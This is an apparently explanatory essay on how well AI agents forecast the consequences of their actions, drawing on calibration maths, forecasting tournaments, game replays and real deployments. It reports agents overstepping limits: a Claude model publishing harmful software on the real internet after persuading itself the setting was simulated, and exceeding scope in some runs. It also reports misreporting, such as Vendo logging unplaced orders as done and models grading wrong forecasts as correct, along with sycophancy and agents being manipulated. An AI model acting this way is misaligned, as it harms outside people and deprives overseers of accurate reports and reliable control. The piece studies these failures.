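The agent has still chosen sensibly, since picking at random would deliver zero on average and perfect forecasts would deliver 0.19. But it may wrongly expect to get 0.29. If acting has drawbacks equivalent to 0.20, the agent then expects a net gain of 0.09 and gets a net loss of 0.08 on average. The same happens with risks, so the agent that sent the safest-looking of its twenty drafts tended to underestimate the danger.

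The gap between forecast and result grows as the agent considers more actions. With 1,000 possible actions, the one with the highest forecast would have a forecast of about 0.51 and an actual result of about 0.21. The agent gets a better result from the longer search, but its forecast is too high by 0.30 instead of 0.17.

The remedy is shrinkage, which means moving each forecast towards the average. If m is the average effect and f the original forecast,

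shrunk forecast = m + k(f − m)

With m = 0 and k = 0.41, the winning forecast of 0.29 shrinks to 0.12, which is the action's actual effect on average. Shrinkage leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged if they are all equally noisy, but it can change which action ranks first if some are noisier than others. Suppose one action has a forecast of 0.30 with an error SD of 0.20, and another has a forecast of 0.20 with an error SD of 0.05. With the same spread of true effects, the first forecast shrinks to 0.06 and the second to 0.16, so the agent should take the second action.

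An agent can estimate k from past forecasts by fitting a line that predicts actual effects from forecast effects and taking its slope. For the papers released since May 2026, Vivalt reports slopes of 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5. If one action's forecast was 0.10 SD higher than another's, its effect was on average 0.086 to 0.090 SD higher. These forecasts already include most of the necessary shrinkage, probably because Vivalt asked for an average that allowed for uncertainty. If the same slopes applied to the agent's choice, a chosen action that looked 0.29 better than average would actually be about 0.25 better.

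These slopes may well not apply to a choice among similar treatments. Vivalt calculated them across questions from studies on very different subjects. A model can easily predict that months of tutoring will do more than a one-line reminder, and this alone raises the slope. Among twenty versions of the same reminder, the true effects might have an SD of only 0.02 and the forecast errors an SD of 0.04. The slope, k, would then be 0.2, and the version with the highest forecast would be predicted to beat the average by 0.08 but would actually beat it by less than 0.02. To find the right slope, researchers would have to compare forecasts with results within single experiments that test many similar treatments, as megastudies do.

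The actions in Vivalt's sample also came from researchers, who had not chosen them for their high forecasts. An agent that keeps rewriting an announcement until the forecast improves is in effect selecting wording that the forecasting model overrates. The model's errors are then no longer random, and a slope estimated from ordinary experiments could be far too high. It would be safer to use the forecasts to pick a few candidates and try each on a small random group of employees. Those results need shrinkage too, but the agent's search has not exploited the errors in them.

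How cautious an agent should be also affects which action it picks. Vivalt found that ranking treatments by an optimistic forecast, the 90th percentile, instead of the average would change between 21% and 40% of the choices for someone selecting the top 10%. An optimistic ranking might suit a charity looking for a rare breakthrough, but an agent trying to avoid harm would rank its actions by a pessimistic forecast.

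### What trials leave out

A model could forecast every trial correctly and still mislead an agent about the effect of taking the same action across a whole population. Suppose a town has 100 job seekers and 50 vacancies each month, and employers fill every vacancy. A trial gives coaching to 10 of the job seekers, and six of them find work instead of the usual five. That leaves 44 jobs for the other 90 people. So 60% of the coached group found work, compared with 49% of the rest, a measured effect of 11 percentage points.

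Encouraged by the trial's result, the town coaches everyone. There are still 50 jobs for 100 people, so employment doesn't change. The trial measured the advantage of being coached when most rivals are not, and part of that advantage came at the expense of the control group. Other effects grow with scale. A messaging app is more useful when all of a person's friends have it, so a trial that gives it to a few strangers will underestimate its effect.

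Short trials miss how people adapt over time, as workers did in the inflation example. A two-month trial of weekly announcements would not show how employees read the hundredth one, after they have learned what the company tends to leave out. Researchers can run longer trials, but by the time a five-year trial ends, nobody will still be using the language model that forecast its results.

Trials also cover a narrow range of actions. Researchers mostly test treatments they expect to help, and ethics committees reject those likely to do serious harm. When Vivalt coded the outcomes so that higher values were better, few effects were negative. The models' good record is therefore weak evidence of how well they recognise harmful actions, which a safety check requires them to do.

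Ashokkumar's team tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a Covid vaccine. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone pick the most effective ones from an existing collection. An agent could use the same forecasts to avoid spreading such posts. But nobody runs trials of leaking a confidential document or cutting off a hospital's supplier, so we have no measured effects with which to calculate a calibration slope for actions like these.

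## Forecasting tournaments and a game world that can be run twice

Nobody runs randomised trials of wars, elections or stock-market listings, so researchers test predictions of such events in forecasting tournaments, where the organisers score each answer once the outcome is known. The strongest human competitors are superforecasters, people whose past predictions of public events have ranked among the most accurate. By 2026 AI systems had roughly caught up with them. But tournaments mostly test P(Y), the probability that an event Y will happen, whereas an agent choosing an action needs P(Y | do(a)), the probability that Y will happen if it takes action a. A strategy game that researchers can save, alter and replay comes closer to testing the second kind of prediction.

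### How close AI systems are to superforecasters

ForecastBench gives AI forecasters 500 questions in each round. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from published series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from websites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on or forecast public events. Answering dataset questions mostly involves looking up figures and working out base rates, which language models do quickly and thoroughly. Market questions more often require judgement about a one-off event.

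In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

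"Statistically indistinguishable" means the data don't rule out equal accuracy, though they don't prove it. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap like the observed one about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. The institute says the results fit equal accuracy better than AI superiority.

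The humans and the AI systems also answered different questions. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have since resolved. To allow for differences in difficulty, ForecastBench takes a forecaster's mean squared error on market questions and subtracts that of the market price. For the superforecasters this gives

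0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173

A negative result means the forecaster beat the market. Cassi's result was −0.0220, with a 95% interval from −0.040 to −0.006. The superforecasters' interval, from −0.035 to −0.002, overlaps most of Cassi's, so the difference between them could easily be luck.

The subtraction works only if beating the market is equally hard on every question. Dominus found that it is easier on questions where the market is unsure. But for the questions the superforecasters answered, correcting for this changed their result by only 0.0006.

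The institute warns that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with new kinds of questions.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied the same month in *Not So Fast*. It objects that AI systems keep improving while the human record they are compared with has not changed since 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although randomised trials have shown that teams do better than individuals.

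Good Judgment also considers many of the questions too easy to test judgement well. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can answer these fairly well using sports statistics and climate data.

Its last objection is that a system could look like a good forecaster by simply repeating market prices. ForecastBench shows competitors the market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

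Dominus calculated what such a copier would score. The Brier index, which ForecastBench uses, converts Brier scores to a scale on which higher is better:

Brier index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Copying the displayed price, which is ten days old by the time forecasts are due, would score about 70.9 on market questions, and copying the latest price would score about 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so both must have done more than copy prices.

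The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Copying is therefore no reason to think the comparison favoured the machines, but it does make weaker systems look better than they are. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Dominus describes them as doing worse than the price they were shown, which is slightly unfair because the test compared them with a newer, more accurate price.

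ForecastBench ran its own baseline models, which have no access to news, on the same questions with and without the market price. They typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. The result without the price is the most worrying one for an agent considering its own action, because no market quotes a price for outcomes such as whether a company announcement will start a rumour.

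### Ten bots against ten professionals

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a tournament called FutureEval that avoids several of these problems. Its human benchmark is a team of ten professional forecasters who answer new questions each season, see one another's forecasts and discuss them. They get three days for each question. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period without seeing the professionals' answers. Metaculus forms the bot team from the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions.

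For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts each average score into a single forecast: the probability the bots would have given the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 80%.

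| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71.5% |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 73.2% |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67.0% |
| Spring 2025 | −20.03 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 | 79.8% |

The figures up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the latest from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, which implies roughly the interval in the table. Either the professionals or the bots may still have been somewhat better.

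The improvement between spring 2025 and spring 2026 is too large to be luck, since the two intervals are far apart. Easier questions could explain part of it, because two teams score about the same when both find the answer obvious. In July, Good Judgment still cited Metaculus' professionals as leading "by a large margin", but that was no longer true in either 2026 season.

The best individual forecasters are still human. In the summer tournament, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

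### Forecasting the Federal Reserve

The Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the financial markets and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, using past decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment, the AI system did about as well as the market but no better. In its reasoning for one meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and the newspaper concluded that the system lacked the judgement to see where the market was wrong.

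Superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market stood in the low 90s and the AI system dropped below 90% before catching up. The Fed cut rates, but this is limited evidence of the superforecasters' skill, because a market forecast of 92% has a squared error of only 0.0064 when a cut happens. If the Fed hadn't cut, the superforecasters' squared error would have been 0.154 higher than the market's, enough to cancel their advantage from 24 meetings like this one.

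The Fed normally announces only eight rate decisions a year, so the test covered about 14 at most. A longer record makes luck a less likely explanation. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports that in an earlier comparison by the newspaper, superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than the futures market in 2024 and 2025.

### Testing on the past without giving away the answers

The Financial Times used past decisions because waiting for new ones takes years. As with economic forecasts, a model may already have seen the outcome in training, and telling it to ignore what it knows does not work. A forecaster that searches the web can also find the answer by accident. An old web address may now show an updated page, and a search engine may rank a page first because of something that happened after the forecast date. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus' own analyses and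 other research, casts doubt on earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, mostly because they relied on backtests, which use events that have already happened.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a stricter backtest. The researchers wrote or collected 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, after the training data of all tested models ended. The models could search about 20 million news pages captured before that date, as well as the live web. A separate language model, which saw neither the question nor the answer, checked the live pages and withheld 16% of them because they contained later information or had no clear date.

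The precautions seem to have worked. Without search, the best model scored only 55.0 on the Brier index, so it probably didn't know the outcomes. About four fifths of the improvement from searching came from the old news archive, which cannot contain later events.

Wang and colleagues also blocked prediction-market sites, and the leading models still matched the market price on the 54 questions for which Polymarket had one. This is better evidence than anything from ForecastBench that models aren't just copying market prices, although news articles may sometimes quote market odds. The models evidently gathered much of the public information that traders had used, but an agent sending an internal announcement has far less to look up.

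Despite good average scores, the models also reasoned poorly on some questions. With or without search, they did worse than a constant forecast of 50% on about a quarter of the questions. Some relied on a specific rumour on social media rather than a newer official statement. Others followed a wrong consensus, as when every published forecast overestimated a film's opening weekend. They sometimes applied a correct fact to the wrong case, for example by using the production schedule of a different coin.

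### Forecasts that contradict each other

A candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so the second event must be at least as probable as the first. Language models often break such rules, because users typically ask each question separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of these violations for GPT-5.1 with web search. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the model's forecasts had a mean squared violation of 0.047, which is about what it would get by giving 61% to both.

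Forcing the numbers to add up removes the contradiction but doesn't show which forecast was wrong. Yuan and colleagues instead trained a small language model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. This reduced contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%.

Consistency matters more for an agent than for a tournament competitor, because an action's effect is the difference between two forecasts. In the announcement example, the agent has to notice that sending the message lowers the risk of rumours from 25% to 20%. Suppose each of its two forecasts has an independent error with an SD of 10 points. The error in the difference then has an SD of

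√(10² + 10²) = 14 points

This is almost three times the effect, so the agent would often get even the direction wrong, although each forecast on its own might do respectably in a tournament. If the agent made both forecasts together, from the same picture of the company, many of the errors would cancel.

### What tournament questions leave out

A bot that forecasts how many cars Tesla will deliver has no influence over the deliveries, and FutureEval hides the bots' forecasts from the professionals. There is therefore little of the feedback that complicates a published election forecast. The bot also does not have to predict its own later behavior, unlike an agent that makes an announcement and expects to answer questions about it.

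In a forecasting tournament, someone else also chooses the questions. A typical FutureEval question was whether OpenAI would file initial papers for a stock-market listing before 15 March 2026. It specifies the event, the deadline and the authority involved. Nobody asks the communications agent about rumours, so it has to think of that possibility itself, among the thousands of things an announcement might change.

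de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, makes a related complaint about single probabilities. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI is now close to top human performance. But people making decisions also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it less so. AI could help here because it can explore many alternatives cheaply.

Tournaments could ask conditional questions about what would happen if somebody took a certain action, but only one history occurs, so questions about actions nobody took never resolve. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to, who were working on a better test, thought AI was still worse at conditional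 questions than top superforecasters but expected it to improve gradually.

Even a correct conditional forecast gives P(Y | a), not P(Y | do(a)). In Alexander's example, a bad economy may help the Democrats win an election and then continue, so their win could predict a bad economy without causing it. Alexander suggests that an AI could make a separate forecast for every combination of background conditions, as the announcement example treated crisis weeks and calm weeks separately. Ten yes-or-no conditions would produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for a machine. The method still fails if the conditions omit an important common cause. At least one company is trying something like it, but nobody has studied how well it works.

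### Replaying a game with one thing changed

A computer game can be run more than once, with different results. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology, trade and fight, with the computer playing all sides. The researchers saved each game at turn 60 and gave language models a report on it, containing maps and a list of figures and events (about 300 lines in the published example). The models then answered questions about turns 90 to 270, and the researchers had the computer continue the game to get the correct answers.

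In one game, a civilisation called Komi had 19 cities and 261 gold at turn 60. One question was whether it would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. Another was how many cities it would have, and the models gave a range of possible values and their probabilities. There were 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numerical ones, from 11 games.

Because the game is a saved file, the researchers can also change one thing in a copy and let the computer play both versions. A model's forecast for the changed copy is a forecast of P(Y | do(a)), and the researchers can score it against what happens in that copy.

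### How the errors grow

Lee and colleagues report detailed results for nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made almost no mistakes about the situation at turn 60, so they could read the reports well. On numerical questions, their average error was 4.8 times as large when predicting 210 turns ahead as when predicting 30 turns ahead.

For yes-or-no questions, the models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.287 at 150 turns, then recovered slightly to 0.264 at 210. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the long-range forecasts were worse than forecasts made with no information. Freeciv's unpredictability cannot explain this, because a forecaster could have answered 50% however chaotic the game was. The models failed to fall back on something like the base rate when the future was too distant to predict.

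The models' errors about bad outcomes were especially dangerous. For each numerical question, a model gave a value that the true figure should fall below only 10% of the time. In a companion analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, the actual treasury fell below that value about half the time at 180 and 210 turns. A player who relied on these forecasts would have treated a roughly even chance of severe losses as a 10% risk. Ruin is common in such games, and in the game with Komi, two of the five civilisations held no territory by turn 60.

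These errors grow because of both the game's own unpredictability and the models' mistakes, so their growth doesn't reveal Freeciv's predictability horizon. Lee and colleagues propose separating the two causes by playing on from the same saved game many times with different random numbers, then comparing each forecast with how often the event happened.

### What the two interventions measured

Lee and colleagues either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. Each model made one forecast without information about the change and another with it. The researchers scored both forecasts against what happened in the changed game. The intervention gain is how much closer the second forecast was than the first.

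The average gain was positive for all nine models, between 0.029 and 0.057 for the republic and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold. Knowing about the change therefore helped them predict the changed game. However, a positive gain doesn't mean that a model predicted the effect of the change correctly.

Suppose Komi ends up with more than 25 cities both with and without the extra gold, and a model gave this a 60% chance without the gold and 70% with it. Raising the forecast from 60% to 70% reduces the model's squared error in the changed game from 0.16 to 0.09, a gain of 0.07. But the model predicted that the gold would matter, and in these two runs the gold didn't change the outcome. The model may have gained simply because its first forecast was too low and any upward revision helped.

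To score a forecast of the gold's effect, researchers would have to run each version many times and compare the difference in outcomes with the difference between the two forecasts. If Komi passed 25 cities in 60% of the runs without the gold and 65% with it, measuring that five-point effect with a standard error of one point would take almost 5,000 runs of each version, which is possible in a computer game but not in a real society.

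Lee and colleagues also ran a placebo test on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to check whether the word "if" alone changed its forecasts. The conditional wording hardly mattered, since the model's Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing in the game. With the real condition about the republic, the score was 0.360, so the model was evidently responding to the content of the change.

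We can infer little from the 0.360 about whether the model responded well, because Lee and colleagues don't make clear which version of the game supplied the outcomes for this score. If it was the original game, we should expect a worse score, because the model was forecasting a republic that never came about there. If it was the changed game, the forecasts were much worse than always answering 50%, but they could still have produced a positive intervention gain if the forecasts made without knowing about the republic were even worse.

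### From a game to people

Lee and colleagues call these interventions demonstrations, too small to be a proper benchmark. In their human comparison, which was also small, ten people answered 24 numerical questions, and their combined forecast did no better than assigning equal probability to every option. Nobody yet knows how well superforecasters would do.

The newest of the nine models were about a year old by the end of 2026, and later ones may do better. Across 30 models, those that forecast real events well on ForecastBench also tended to do well in Freeciv, with a rank correlation of 0.43, or 0.63 for questions 30 turns ahead. Skill at ordinary forecasting therefore seems to transfer somewhat, at least over short periods. Alexander hopes that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts will be similar in the game and in the real world. This is plausible but untested.

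The rival civilisations in Freeciv follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that success against them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. The experiment also changes the game from outside by adding 500 gold to Komi's treasury, and the rivals' behaviour doesn't depend on who sent the gold or why. Human players who saw a neighbour receive it might suspect a secret alliance and prepare for war. The gold's effect would then depend on their suspicions as much as on what Komi bought with it.

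A better test of whether a model can forecast the results of its own actions would have it play the game. Before each important move, it would forecast the results of that move and of the best alternative, and the researchers would then continue the game from both. The model would have to predict its own later moves as well as its rivals'. Lee and colleagues also suggest using simulated societies, in which language models play the characters, to test whether forecasters can predict how others behave under social pressure.

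## AI agents acting among real people

Researchers can replay a game of Freeciv with one thing changed, but they can't do the same with events in a real shop. Developers have nevertheless begun to let language models act among real people, and some have published the results. The models rarely recorded their predictions, so observers usually have to infer them from the models' actions.

An agent's action can turn out badly because the agent misjudged how people would respond. The agent may also have misunderstood its situation, for instance by mistaking real customers for simulated ones, or been wrong about what it would do later. Or it may never have considered the consequences of the action.

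### Claude runs a shop

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, as Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes it, was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had some starting money and an instruction to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers online and used the office chat to talk to customers, almost all of whom were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, acted as the wholesaler.

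Claudius lost money, most steeply when it bought a large batch of tungsten cubes and priced them below cost. One employee had asked for a cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It also charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take one for free, and kept selling it at that price after a customer pointed this out. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

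Customers also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it gave some items away. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. Extra sales can make up for a discount only if the shop still earns a profit on each item, which Claudius could have checked from the cost price without forecasting demand. For example, if a drink costs the shop $2.40 and normally sells for $3, a 25% discount lowers the price to $2.25, so the shop loses 15 cents on each one and loses more as sales rise.

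Some of these may not have been forecasting errors. Anthropic suspects that the model's training to be helpful made it act more like a friend who wants to be nice than like a shopkeeper. Such an agent might foresee the loss and grant the discount anyway. Without a record of the sales Claudius expected, nobody can tell whether it failed to foresee the losses or accepted them.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in its second phase. Newer models ran it, the software showed what each item had cost, and Claudius could check suppliers' websites. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before promising anything. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both were more realistic.

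Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80%. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the manager may have done more harm than good. It notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots. A second opinion from the same model is therefore a weak check on a forecast.

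Anthropic made several changes at once, and the employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals, so it's hard to say how much any single change helped. Claudius remained easy to manipulate. Journalists testing it at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded it to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

By June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that humans could run Anthropic's office vending machine much better than the AI did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes him as saying that after six months it was doing so well that "it started to become a bit boring". Petersson gave no figures, and his company builds such agents, but he also acknowledged that they do worse in more complicated businesses.

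### Forecasts of their own success

The AI agent running one of those businesses explicitly forecast the result of its own actions. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and gave the agent, called Luna, $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna said it could do so within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who visited in September, after five months, and found $60,000 left and no profit, so the founders' forecast was better than Luna's.

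Mona, another of the company's agents, runs a café in Stockholm that has also struggled. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days, running the model costs at least as much as the café earns in sales.

In December 2026 Andon Labs published a larger test. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the rules, and Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives the results for each business, which add up as follows:

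| Model | Sales in all five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses did worse than if they had done nothing. Three days is too short to judge a business, since start-up costs come first. But the ranking mostly rewards low spending, so it provides very little evidence of which model best predicted what customers wanted.

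A controlled study of football forecasts gives better evidence of how accurately models estimate their own abilities. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches and place virtual bets of up to $100 on each. When a model gives its preferred outcome a 55% chance, it is also forecasting a 55% chance that its pick is right. The models' picks were right 65% to 68% of the time, and all four were underconfident, with an average gap of 7 to 12 percentage points between stated confidence and actual success. The underconfidence may have been partly luck, because favourites did somewhat better than the betting odds implied.

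Betting against the market's favourite implies that a model's forecast is more accurate than the odds. Claude Opus 4.8 bet this way 58% of the time and lost 24% of the money it staked on those bets. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often and lost 14% and 12%. Grok made a profit on such bets but placed only five. The models were thus overconfident when they disagreed with the market, although they were underconfident in their picks, which mostly agreed with it.

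After each match, the models were given the score and graded their own forecasts. Gemini graded 86% of its wrong picks as incorrect, while ChatGPT graded only 36% of its wrong picks as incorrect and another 55% as "partially correct". An agent that grades itself this generously will have trouble learning from its record how much to trust its next forecast, although "partially correct" can be a fair description of a forecast that gave the actual result a 30% chance.

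The models could not influence the matches, so the study tested how accurately they could assess their own judgement, not whether they could predict their own behaviour.

### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of data belonging to a fictional company. They were told there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it.

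If nothing that happens in a simulation harms outsiders, the probability that an action a does so is

P(harm | do(a)) = P(real) × P(harm | do(a), real)

where P(real) is the probability that the setting is real. Mythos 5 seems to have understood the last factor. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that early in the run the model reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack, and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

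Anthropic said in July that the models had believed this, but revised that view in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, after finding that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet at only about 1% of its steps.

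Those two figures don't prove bias by themselves, because the copies lacked the context of the exercise. The model in the run had good reason to expect a simulation, and a good simulation looks real. But repeated evidence should eventually outweigh that expectation. Suppose the instructions justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each independent sign of reality was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven such signs, the odds would be 2⁷ to 99, or 128 to 99, in favour of the real internet.

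Researchers restarted Mythos 5's run from many different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. That figure later fell to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the software, even though the model had by then seen far more evidence that the internet was real.

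Besides misjudging the probability, Mythos 5 probably gave too little weight to the harm it could cause. In one restarted run, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When a researcher asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%. An agent that took the harm seriously would probably have stopped at 5%, because stopping would have lost it only a point in an exercise.

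The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional company. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model stopped when it discovered its mistake, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode, so the first run is weak evidence of good judgement.

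In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately turned on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, so a mistaken set-up can't explain every such case.

Newer models do somewhat better. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so it's unclear what they would do on the real internet.

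### What an agent will do later

Agents also mispredict their own behavior. Mythos 5 said it would not take its next step if the target were real. Anthropic tested this by restarting the run just before the model committed to its plan and adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it continued with the plan in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs.

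An explicit message that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the software by the original route. The model had therefore predicted its own behaviour about right for when it knew the target was real, but wrongly for when it only had strong reason to suspect this. An overseer relying on the model's promise would have needed to know that it didn't cover the second case.

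The effect of a reminder also faded quickly. Researchers inserted a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and counted how often the model stopped:

| Model's own turns since the reminder | Share of reruns that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

To predict its own behaviour accurately, the model would have needed to foresee how much its next few actions would weaken its resolve. Anthropic used other AI models to classify most of the results and simulate some of the responses from outside systems, so the exact percentages are less certain than the differences between them.

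The shop agents had similar trouble. Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, then began offering them again within days. It once promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the staff policy it had written. Vendo, an agent that Andon Labs asked to buy supplies for a conference, recorded some orders as complete when it hadn't placed them, then bought everything the night before the event.

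These failures are much more ordinary than the theoretical limits that may make perfect self-prediction impossible for some agents. The agents forgot what they had decided, or gave in when a customer asked politely. Better memory would help with the forgetting, and a short record of an agent's past behaviour is enough to predict that it will give in.

### When the developer does the predicting

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The action in this case was the release, and OpenAI's staff, not the model, had to predict its effects, but their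 pre-release tests failed to reveal them.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records how a user feels about one reply and doesn't measure how weeks of agreement affect them. Predicting the ratings more accurately would not have helped, and could have made the problem worse by showing OpenAI how to make the model even more agreeable.

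OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million users a week, so even rare effects mattered. If an update seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would harm 50,000 people, and a trial with 1,000 users would have less than a 10% chance of including any of them. OpenAI also had few earlier releases against which to check its expectations, since GPT-4o had received only five major updates (Willison, 2025).

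OpenAI could at least reverse its action within days, but withdrawing the update could not undo anything users had already done on its advice.

### Which errors would better forecasting fix?

Better forecasting would help most with errors about how people respond. An agent that knew how many customers wanted candles or would buy at a lower price would run a better shop. A developer would also benefit from better forecasts of how a new model will affect its users, provided they cover effects that matter and not just ratings. But Claudius could have avoided some of its most expensive mistakes just by comparing two prices.

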